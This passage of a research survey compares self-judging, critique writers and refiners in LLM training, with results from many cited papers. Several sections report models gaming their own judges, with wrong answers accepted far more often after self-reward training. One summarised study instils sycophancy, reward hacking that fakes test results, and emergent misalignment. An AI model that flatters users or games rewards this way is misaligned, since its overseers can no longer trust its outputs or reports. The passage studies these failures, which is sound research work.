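*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) tests this with an answer key that neither the actor nor the judge sees. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from the GSM8K collection, then judged them itself. To keep accuracy low, the actor had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. The model was then trained with DPO to prefer the accepted answers over the rejected ones. The experiment ran for two rounds and was repeated three times.

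On 1,319 separate problems, the model, acting as judge, accepted 71.6% of its own answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When the reward came from an answer key instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge did not accept a larger share of answers. The self-assigned reward, rather than DPO alone, therefore caused the rise in acceptance.

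The difference between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error. The judge accepts right answers that it does not wrongly reject, and wrong answers that it wrongly accepts:

acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

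gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. The share of answers it accepted (0.716) exceeded the share that were right (0.209) by 0.507, which equals 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036. After training, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers in one of the three runs, and the same formula gives a gap of 0.716. The average gap over all three runs was 0.735. More than two thirds of this final gap existed before training, because the untrained judge already accepted most wrong answers.

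No false-positive rate can exceed 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. An accurate actor leaves little room for inflation:

| Actor and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
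| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The judge was still unreliable when the actor could reason. After training, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers, although few answers were wrong.

### Can other model families catch these mistakes?

The study also gave the actor's answers to judges that had played no part in the training. A panel of three families, made up of the actor itself, a Llama model and a Gemma model, accepted an answer only if all three did. These figures come from one run:

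| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Discrimination, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the actor itself | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% → 55.2% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the actor had trained only against itself. Even before training, the Llama and Gemma judges were worse at this than the actor. Judges from a different model family had no advantage here, while the larger Qwen model was somewhat better throughout. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% over three runs. If its members had erred independently, it would have accepted 47% in this run.

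The share of wrong answers accepted rose by 9 points with Llama as the judge and by 25 points with the actor as the judge, so some of what the actor had learned worked only on its own judgment. Training against the Llama judge also left a smaller gap, 0.40 instead of 0.61 on the same 128 test problems.

Training with the whole panel as the reward didn't solve the problem either. The panel accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 73% afterwards. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was not on the panel accepted 56% before and 85% afterwards. The paper explains this with a simple model in which all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible to all of them, no way of counting their votes can separate wrong answers from right ones.

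The result can also occur with a non-Qwen actor, but not in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both actor and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A Qwen judge also accepted wrong answers from the inflated runs that it checked.

### Making the judge answer first

Changing the judging procedure helped far more than changing the judge. The ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently. With a stronger instruction to recompute the answer and reject the actor's answer when uncertain, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained actor's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the actor's, it accepted 1.2%. The actor's answer was visible in both cases.

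A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which shows that the judge had been following the answer it was shown. Llama-3.1-8B's discrimination also rose, from 0.08 to 0.91, when it had to answer first.

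The method also worked as a reward. In further runs, Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the actor's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs. The new reward prevented inflation, but the actor's accuracy hardly changed.

The experiment favours this remedy because its judge was much better than its actor, a gap that few pipelines have. With its reasoning restricted, the actor solved about 20% of the problems, while the same model solved 93% as an independent judge. The actors also had at most 14 billion parameters and trained on only a few hundred problems. In the Gemma runs, the independent solver could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so extra reasoning may account for part of the improvement there.

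Having the judge answer first doesn't help when it cannot solve the problem. In a programming test, judges picked from 16 candidate programs for each problem. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap between acceptance and accuracy fell from 0.378 to 0.227, but for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge it rose from 0.588 to 0.637. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out most open-ended writing.

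Shared mistakes become important again when actor and judge are equally able. For a judge that answers first and accepts only a match,

false-positive rate = share of the actor's errors where the judge is also wrong × share of those where both give the same wrong answer

Suppose the judge fails on half of the questions that the actor gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures, the average that Kim and colleagues found on four-option questions, the judge accepts 30% of the actor's wrong answers. If they matched at the chance rate of one third, it would accept 17%. Using a different model as the judge can lower either its failure rate on these questions or how often its wrong answers match the actor's. A copy of the actor, given the same chance to reason, will probably repeat more of the actor's mistakes than a different model would.

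### When a self-judge nearly matches larger judges

*Grad2Reward* reports a much better result for self-judging. Its judge is a frozen copy of the initial actor. The method also calculates how much each token of the answer contributed to the judge's verdict, and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly.

The actor was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on medical and scientific questions. Its average score on four tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6 when it judged its own answers. With separate judges, it reached 44.7 with Llama-3.1-8B, 45.2 with Qwen2.5-7B and 45.3 with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters. Using a judge 20 times the actor's size thus raised the score by less than one point over self-judging.

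The marking guides helped because the judge did not have to decide what a good answer should contain. The guides cannot be the whole explanation, because Dash and colleagues also used checklists and found that stronger outside judges had a large advantage.

In *Grad2Reward*, another Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored the final answers against marking guides, without an answer key. If the actor had learned to write answers that only appeared to meet the criteria, this grader could have scored them highly too, as the larger judges did in the maths experiment. The study shows that training with a small self-judge can raise a larger model's scores for the answers almost as much as training with larger judges can, but it doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate.

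*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* checks results against human labels for three of its four tasks, which include recognising sentiment and humour. A frozen copy of the actor supplied the reward in one of two ways. It either judged the answers directly, or listed observations that would support one of two competing answers over the other and checked each observation against the recording or text. For example, if "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, it might check whether the speaker's tone fits the words.

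| Task | Untrained model | Direct self-judging | Comparing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Sentiment | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Humour | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| User preferences | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

With the same judge, the better procedure turned a loss into a gain on humour and added almost 29 points on preferences. The study also reports that comparing evidence reversed 43% of the direct judge's errors on humour and 50% on sentiment. The test scores are more convincing than these two percentages, which are weak evidence because a coin toss would reverse half of the errors.

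### What happens to unwanted traits?

A judge can also miss a fault that isn't a wrong answer, such as a habit of flattering the user. If the actor and the judge share the habit, training may strengthen it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, researchers tested this by deliberately giving each model one of four faults, then training it further on its own outputs.

The first fault was sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposed the correct answer to a maths problem and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm incorrect answers too. The second was reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes, for example by writing a program that returns the expected test results without doing the task. The third was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice in one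 narrow area makes it behave harmfully in other areas too. The fourth was reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

Two of the seven training methods resemble the arrangements in this report. In self-refinement, the model revised its draft and then trained on the revision. In the study's version of self-rewarding, the model wrote one answer, scored it and trained on the answer with the score in front. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' loop, this version did not compare several answers or use DPO.

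Self-refinement raised the rate of sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points, and self-rewarding raised it by 6.0. Across all methods, only 25% of runs reduced sycophancy, while 63% reduced reward hacking and 72% reduced emergent misalignment. The misleading patterns in reviews did not change consistently.

The researchers suggest that training on a model's own outputs strengthens behaviour that is consistent across answers and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacks differed widely. Models trained on their own most likely answers, without scoring or revising them, became no more sycophantic, so the scoring and revising seem to matter for sycophancy.

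When an outside reward model chose among the answers, sycophancy still rose and the other two faults still declined. Choosing the highest-scoring answer strengthens a trait if answers with that trait tend to score higher, and flattering answers may score higher with an outside judge as well as with the model itself.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault, but hardly changed in versions that had already been through alignment training. For reward hacking, replacing up to half of the training answers with ones from the original, unaltered 8-billion-parameter model reduced the fault further, but using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made the training less effective.

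A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs, even when the outputs seem unrelated to the trait, if the two models share a common base. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. The effect may be fragile, since *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports trying to include it and failing to produce it reliably across models and datasets. Where it occurs, separate weights give little protection if both models started from the same base. The risk is probably greater with a refiner, whose text the actor learns to reproduce, than with a judge that passes on only a score.

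## Does revision work better with a separate critique writer or refiner?

Developers divide the work of revision in three ways. One model can draft, criticise and rewrite an answer. A separate critique writer can comment on the actor's draft, which the actor then revises. Or a separate refiner can rewrite the actor's draft.

A fair test of whether separate weights help would train one model and a pair of models on the same data with the same compute. Most studies instead add a trained component to an untrained pipeline, so their gains combine the effects of separate weights and extra training.

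### One model for every step

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, to improve the answers in a training set. The model lists an answer's weaknesses, rewrites the answer, and compares the two versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it judges the new version better, it repeats the process with that version, up to a limit of ten rounds. Otherwise it keeps the old version and stops.

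The comparison step matters more the longer the loop runs. When GPT-4 judged answers from the same loop with and without this step, it had no clear preference after two rounds, but with more rounds it chose the answers produced with the step up to 72.5% of the time. The fifth version beat the second in 81% of comparisons with the step and in only 33% without it.

Cayir and colleagues also had the model repeat its comparisons ten times, with the two answers in random order. It always chose the first revision over the original. By the fourth revision it repeated its earlier choice about 80% of the time, and at the point where it had stopped revising, only about half the time. Either the last revision was no better, or the model could no longer detect an improvement. A different judge might show which explanation is right. The team suggests voting among several judges but tested only the one-model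 version.

Fine-tuning on the revised answers helped modestly. Llama 3.3 70B won 51.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the original answers, and 53.0% or 54.3% after training on the revised ones (the paper gives both figures).

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a score, a reason for the score, a suggestion and a rewritten answer, in that order. A second model supplies the marking criteria. GPT-5 produced the 1.2 million training examples, and the team kept only those on which two other large models gave the same score. Each suggestion had to name a concrete edit, such as adding a step that rules out negative numbers before the conclusion.

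The team then retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with parts of the critique missing:

| What the model writes before the new answer | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason and suggestion | 73.5% |
| Score and suggestion | 60.5% |
| Score and reason | 61.6% |
| Nothing | 62.4% |

A full critique added 11 points, but half of one gave no improvement. GPT-5 also graded the results and may favour models trained on its output, but all four versions had learned from its rewrites. So a critique can help a model revise even when the same model writes both the critique and the revision.

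However, the trained models were not unusually good refiners. A trained 7-billion-parameter model improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. An untrained Ministral model with twice as many parameters improved 73.8%, and an untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made only 4.3% worse.

### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

Training a critique writer is harder than training a judge, because a critique has no answer key. Two critiques of the same faulty program can have little in common and both be useful. But if a computer can test the revised program, the critique can earn whatever the revision earns:

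reward of critique *c* = 1 if *y′* is correct, otherwise 0, where *y′* ~ A(· | *x*, *y*, *c*)

The actor A does the revising here. Motwani and colleagues valued critiques in much the same way.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method for training a critique writer for programming. The critique writer and the actor both start as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and CTRL trains only the critique writer.

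In the first stage, the model writes critiques with hints from running the program. If the program fails only some tests, the hint contains the error message. If it fails all of them, the hint is to start again. The team then fine-tunes the model to write the same critiques without the hints. In the second stage, the model writes several critiques of one program, the actor revises the program once for each critique, and the team uses GRPO to reinforce the critiques whose revisions pass every test. The team also tried PPO, but its value model predicted the usefulness of critiques poorly, and training was unstable.

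These are the results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems:

| Source of the critique | Problems solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88% | – | – |
| The actor itself | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Critique writer after the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critique writer after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
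| The actor itself, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

Reinforcement learning mostly taught the critique writer to leave correct programs alone. It fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o did but broke less than half as many. The last row is the most informative for choosing between one model and two, because it shows that the actor's own untrained weights did just as well as the trained critique writer once they had the test results. The actor had lacked information about the fault, which a separate set of weights does not supply by itself. When there are no tests to run, though, a trained critique writer can partly make up for that missing information.

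A separate critique writer can also help actors that its developers cannot train. Over five rounds on CodeContests, critiques from the trained writer raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 25.5%, while GPT-4o's own critiques left it unchanged. The trained writer had no such advantage on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, where GPT-4o scored 33.4% after one critique from the trained writer, 34.8% after one of its own and 35.4% after one from the untrained Qwen model.

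### When the revision is the only reward

A reward for the revision alone can train a critique writer that judges poorly. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, showed this on school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 critique writer and a fixed actor. They tried three rewards:

- **Revision reward:** 1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0.
- **Change reward:** the revised answer's mark minus the draft's mark.
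- **Correction reward:** 1 for fixing a wrong draft, 0.2 for keeping a right one right, otherwise 0.

The revision and change rewards made the critique writer too cautious, so its critiques preserved correct drafts but rarely got wrong ones fixed. The correction reward made it too aggressive, so its critiques got more wrong drafts fixed but kept making correct ones wrong. Each reward made the writer better at recognising either correct drafts or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

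A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the critique writer puts the chance that a draft is right at *p*. If it approves the draft, the actor changes nothing. If it objects, the actor fixes a wrong draft with probability *m* and breaks a right one with probability *b*. Under the revision reward, objecting pays only if

(1 − *p*) × *m* > *p* × *b*

If the actor fixes 20% of wrong drafts and breaks 40% of right ones, objecting raises the expected reward only when *p*, the probability that the draft is right, is below one third. The critique writer's best choice is therefore to approve many drafts that are probably wrong. The change reward has the same effect, because it only subtracts the draft's mark, which the critique can't change. Under the correction reward, the penalty for a broken draft is 0.2 instead of 1, so the break rate *b* counts for a fifth as much, and objecting raises the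 expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.71. That includes many drafts that are probably right. Under all three rewards, the best verdict depends on how well the actor revises as well as on whether the draft is right.

Xi and colleagues therefore first trained the critique writer to detect errors. In this stage, it assesses each step of the draft and gives a verdict on the final answer. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the answer key, regardless of what the actor does next. In the second stage, it earns the revision reward plus a smaller bonus for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model.

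They compared this with a version of CTRL on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Verdict accuracy is the share of drafts that the critique writer correctly judged right or wrong.

| Critique writer | 3B: accuracy after revision | 3B: verdict accuracy | 7B: accuracy after revision | 7B: verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
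| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The two-stage method judged far more accurately than CTRL, but its advantage in accuracy after revision was smaller. For the 3-billion-parameter model, omitting the first stage lowered accuracy after revision from 48.6% to 47.6%, and omitting the second lowered it to 45.9%. Keeping both stages but removing the bonus and the penalty from the second lowered it to 47.3%.

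Accurate verdicts help less when the actor cannot use them to correct its answers. A 7-billion-parameter critique writer correctly judged 89.2% of the answers that the much larger Qwen2.5-72B gave to 500 MATH problems, but its critiques raised the larger model's accuracy only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

### Critiques of answers without an answer key

A judge can compare a revised summary or dialogue response with its draft, even though no program can grade the revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward from such comparisons. The critique writer produces four critiques of each draft, and the actor writes five revisions from each critique. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then compares every revision with the draft, in both orders. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the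 draft. A critique's utility (CU) is the average score of its five revisions.

The training formula starts from the same result as DPO. The best critique writer *p*\* under this reward satisfies

log( *p*\*(*c*) / *p*(*c*) ) = CU(*c*) / β − log *Z*

where *p* is the untrained writer and *Z* is the rescaling term that cancels out in DPO. Yu and colleagues instead estimate *Z* from the four critiques and train the writer to make the two sides of the equation equal. The size of a critique's lead over the others therefore counts, as well as their order.

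They tested the method, called RCO, with five Llama models as actors. As a control, they trained another critique writer with DPO on critiques that a judge preferred directly, without looking at any revisions. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the revision to the draft, averaged over five kinds of task, and the actors' average accuracy on MATH:

| Source of the critique | Revisions preferred | MATH accuracy |
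|---|---|---|
| No critique, actor revises alone | 72.6% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 75.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on preferred critiques | 72.9% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with RCO | 84.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 82.2% | 36.9% |

The actors' first answers to the MATH problems were right 17.1% of the time. Training the critique writer, Llama 3 8B, on the critiques a judge preferred did not help, but training it on the results of the critiques made it roughly as useful as a model almost nine times its size. Some of the maths gain may come from critiques that contain a better solution, because Llama 3 8B is stronger than some of the Llama 2 actors whose answers it critiqued.

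The judge that supplies this reward may not need separate weights. When the untrained critique writer compared the revisions itself, RCO worked about as well as with larger judges. The team collected those verdicts once, before training, so the judge could not become more lenient during training.

One problem with a reward for better revisions is that a capable actor may improve its draft without using the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how much the critique and the actor each contribute. On 1,000 writing tasks, larger models wrote critiques that a judge rated higher, but the same actor's revisions hardly improved. Giving the same critique to a larger actor improved the revisions much more.

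A judge, gpt-oss-120b, determines the critique writer's reward from the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed the critique, whether the criticized aspect improved and whether the text still fits the instruction. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10. GRPO compares four critiques of the same draft, each followed by a revision from the same actor.

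The team checked whether the content of the critiques mattered by having the untrained actor, Qwen3-8B, revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench, a writing test.

| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A trained writer's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
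| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 1.49 |
| Writer trained on critique quality only | 1.90 |
| Writer trained on revision quality only | 2.11 |
| Writer trained on the whole exchange | 2.78 |

About a third of the largest gain required no critique. The rest depended on a critique of the specific draft. An 8-billion-parameter critique writer trained for this actor wrote better critiques than a model 15 times its size without that training.

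The team then used DPO to train the actor to prefer its successful revisions to its drafts, so that it would write better first answers. Its score rose to 75.41 with critiques from gpt-oss-120b and 75.96 with critiques from the trained critique writer. Alternating between training the writer and the actor raised it to 76.72. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but human raters preferred the actor trained with the trained writer's critiques on 35 of 50 prompts, and the one trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques on seven.

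Critiques also worked best when their writer had trained with the actor that used them. Qwen3-8B reached only 74.62 with critiques from a writer trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama actor. This is a reason to train a critique writer alongside its actor, but not necessarily to use one model for both roles. All the writers compared started from Qwen3-8B and had their own weights, and the study did not test Qwen3-8B criticising its own drafts.

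### A separate refiner

A refiner with its own weights can also do the rewriting. Aligner (Ji et al., 2024) is a small model that takes another model's answer and returns a corrected one. Developers can attach it to a larger model without changing that model's weights.

Yu and colleagues included a 7-billion-parameter Aligner in their tests. GPT-4 rated the original answers 5.25 out of 10 on average, Aligner's corrections 5.40 and the actors' own revisions 5.97. On MATH, Aligner lowered accuracy from 17.1% to 15.6%. The team used the published model without retraining it on their tasks, so the result shows that model's limits more than the design's.

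*SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate refiner to make data for training the actor to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing a story that ends with a given sentence. If the actor writes two separate stories, one may be about Little Red Riding Hood and the other about Hansel and Gretel, and DPO trains the actor on all their differences. A refiner can instead change just the ending of one story, so that the two versions differ mainly in whether they follow the instruction.

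The actor and refiner start from the same base model. In each of three rounds:

1. The actor writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The refiner judges every answer several times, and the majority verdict decides whether it failed.
3. For a failed answer, the refiner writes several revisions and judges each one. If none passes, it revises those revisions in turn, which makes a branching tree.
4. When a revision passes, it forms a DPO pair with the failed answer and trains the actor. The refiner trains on its successful revisions and on verdicts that agreed with the majority.

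After three rounds of SPaR training, Llama 3 8B scored higher on IFEval than GPT-4 Turbo and the same Llama model trained with the self-rewarding and meta-judge methods. SPaR has a separate refiner and also builds its preference pairs differently from those methods, so either difference could explain the advantage. The first refiner and actor had also learned from a stronger model's judgments and answers.

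SPaR uses one model to draft and another to both judge and revise, so it relies heavily on the second model's verdicts. Suppose this refiner accepts 10% of wrong revisions even after majority voting, and its errors are independent. If a search tries eight wrong revisions, the chance that the refiner accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A longer search is therefore more likely to end at a mistake.

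### Separate weights or extra training?

Comparisons between untrained models give little evidence that using a separate critique writer improves revision by itself. Yu and colleagues tested five critique writers of 7 to 13 billion parameters before training them. GPT-4 preferred the revisions to the drafts between 63.6% and 75.8% of the time, depending on the critique writer. For three of the five, the rate was lower than the 72.6% for actors that revised without a critique.

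Xie and colleagues tested untrained coding models of three sizes, with test results available to the critique writer. When revising from their own critiques, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 33% fewer problems than without revision and the 14-billion one 9% fewer, but the 32-billion one solved 50% more. With critiques from the largest model, the smallest still solved 11% fewer. The initial scores were low, so these percentages represent few problems, but the strength of the critique writer and refiner seems to matter more than whether they are the same model.

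Xi and colleagues came closest to a direct test with trained models. They compared their critique writer with SCoRe, a 2024 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach one model to correct its own first attempt. Both approaches used Qwen2.5-7B and the same examples of reasoning, critiques and revisions:

| Arrangement | MATH accuracy | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, reinforcement learning on answers only | 49.8% | – |
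| One model, SCoRe | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Fixed actor, separate writer after fine-tuning only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Fixed actor, separate writer after Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The separate writer trained with Critique-RL beat SCoRe by 1.9 points, even though its actor had no reinforcement learning. But the training methods also differed, and Critique-RL directly rewards correct verdicts. In the smaller model, removing either the first stage or the second stage's verdict bonus and penalty lowered the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, so this reward could account for much of the lead. SCoRe beat the separate writer trained only with fine-tuning by almost five points. In this experiment, the training method mattered more than the number of models. A fairer comparison would also reward SCoRe for correct verdicts.

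Sharing weights between drafting and revising may have a separate advantage if practice at revising improves the first draft. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions with tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. A separate reward model, also based on Qwen3-8B, read each attempt and wrote a critique and a score without seeing the correct answer.

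In the version called Reagent-U, the actor makes several attempts, receives a critique of each and tries again. GRPO puts the first and second attempts into one group. Every attempt earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus 0.3 times the reward model's score. After training, the actor works without critiques, so the tests measure only its first attempts. GAIA and WebWalkerQA test general assistance and web browsing:

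| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Correct answers only | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Correct answers and scores | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| Correct answers, scores and revisions (Reagent-U) | 43.7% | 46.2% |

Adding revisions to the training improved first attempts by 6.8 points on GAIA (seven of 103 questions) and 0.9 points on WebWalkerQA. Training on second attempts makes the model better at answering when it has a critique, so any benefit to first attempts has to come through the shared weights. Batjargal and Tomuro had found no such benefit when they added program repair to a shared adapter, although they trained mostly on repairs and used a much smaller model.

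Reagent-U also trains on two attempts where the score-only version trains on one, and the extra attempts may explain part of its lead. Giving the score-only version twice as many first attempts would test that. Training a separate refiner on the second attempts would then show how much sharing weights with the refiner improves the actor's first attempts.

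## Do jointly trained roles do better with shared or with separate weights?

Several teams have trained the same roles on the same task both with shared weights and with separate weights for each role. Their results differ on which works better, and much of the difference may come from training details that have little to do with weight sharing.

### Three workflows, with one adapter or several

Zeng and colleagues trained three workflows. The evaluator loop runs between a generator and an evaluator and allows up to three attempts per maths problem. In the voting workflow, three voters answer independently and an aggregator picks or combines their answers. In the third, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

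They trained each workflow on maths and on programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each combination had one run with a single adapter for all roles and one with an adapter for each type of role, for 36 runs in total. The three voters share an adapter even in the separate version, and so do the three workers. For every problem, GRPO sampled eight complete passes through the workflow and gave all the roles in a pass the same reward, which was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

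As a control, the team also trained a single model with GRPO just to answer problems, then put it in every role without further training. The table shows the best maths accuracy within 300 training steps, with the control in the last column:

| Workflow | Model size | One adapter for all roles | An adapter per role | Singly trained model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator loop | 0.6B | 29.5% | 39.5% | 32.8% |
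| Evaluator loop | 1.7B | 50.5% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| Evaluator loop | 4B | 65.8% | 75.2% | 71.9% |
| Voting | 0.6B | 28.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| Voting | 1.7B | 46.5% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Voting | 4B | 59.4% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 0.6B | 31.6% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 1.7B | 52.3% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 4B | 69.6% | 67.9% | 76.1% |

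Across both subjects, separate adapters peaked more than two points higher in 13 of the 18 pairs. Four pairs differed by less than two points, which the team counts as a tie. The shared adapter peaked more than two points higher in only one pair, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator loop on programming, at 38.1% against 30.3%. That win is doubtful because the run with separate adapters ended before the shared one reached its peak, and at the last step both runs completed, their scores were within noise of each other. Separate adapters also learned faster in nearly every pair.

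The last column, which is at least as important as the other two, shows that only the evaluator loop with separate adapters clearly beat the singly trained model placed in the same structure. It did better at all three model sizes on maths and at the two smaller sizes on programming. For voting and the orchestrator, training the roles together brought no clear gain over training one model to answer and then prompting it into each role.

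### What the evaluator loop learned

Each attempt at a maths problem was limited to 5,120 tokens, and this limit explained much of the loop's success. The evaluator learned to send back attempts that had hit the limit, and the generator learned to finish them on the next turn.

With separate adapters, the trained 4-billion-parameter evaluator rejected all of the more than 800 wrong attempts that had been cut off, but only one of the 11 wrong answers that were complete. The generator adapted by leaving 60% of its first attempts unfinished, and 98% of those it finished were right.

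At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule worked about as well as the trained evaluator or better. The rule had the generator continue any attempt that had been cut off, and accuracy was 60.4% at 1.7 billion parameters and 74.9% at 4 billion. At 0.6 billion, replacing the evaluator with the rule lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 34.3%. The evaluator's comments at that size had often contained the correct answer before the generator found it, so the evaluator was partly acting as a second solver.

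Raising the token limit also closed most of the gap. With up to 15,360 tokens for a single answer, the singly trained model reached 56.4% and 76.3% at the two larger sizes, while writing about half as many tokens as the loop.

The joint training did not produce a better judge of finished answers. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter evaluator accepted 79% of complete right answers and 33% of complete wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.47. After training with a shared adapter, it accepted 43% of both, a discrimination of about zero. The before and after figures come from different sets of answers, because the generator had changed too. But the reward depended only on the final answer, so an evaluator could be rewarded without giving accurate verdicts.

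### How a short output can take over a shared adapter

The slower learning of the shared adapters has a partly technical cause. Zeng and colleagues, like many users of GRPO, average the loss over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs:

loss = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/|*y*ᵢ|) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Here *N* is the number of outputs in the batch, |*y*ᵢ| is the length of output *i* in tokens, and ℓᵢₜ is the loss on its token *t*. Every output counts equally, regardless of length. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting run on maths, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241, so a token from the aggregator weighed almost 14 times as much as one from a voter.

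The aggregator accounted for between 76% and 90% of the gradient's total size, although it produces only one output in four. A likely reason is that the contributions of individual tokens point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, and they cancel less in the aggregator's short outputs than in outputs of thousands of tokens. When the team averaged over all tokens in the batch instead, the aggregator's share fell to about a quarter or less.

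The imbalance was large on maths, where the role that decides the final answer wrote much less than the roles that solve the problem. It nearly vanished on programming, where the lengths were similar:

| Run with one adapter for all roles | Deciding role's length | Solving role's length | Deciding role's share of outputs | Deciding role's share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 4B, maths | 289 | 1,795 | 25% | 91–96% |
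| Voting, 1.7B, maths | 163 | 2,241 | 25% | 76–90% |
| Evaluator loop, 1.7B, maths | 1,080 | 3,331 | 50% | 79–95% |
| Orchestrator and workers, 4B, maths | 1,021 | 3,200 | 20% | 30–76% |
| Voting, 1.7B, programming | 832 | 875 | 25% | 15–33% |
| Evaluator loop, 0.6B, programming | 873 | 1,300 | 50% | 52–62% |

The aggregator's gradient was just as dominant with separate adapters, but there it changed only the aggregator. With a shared adapter, it also changed the weights the voters use.

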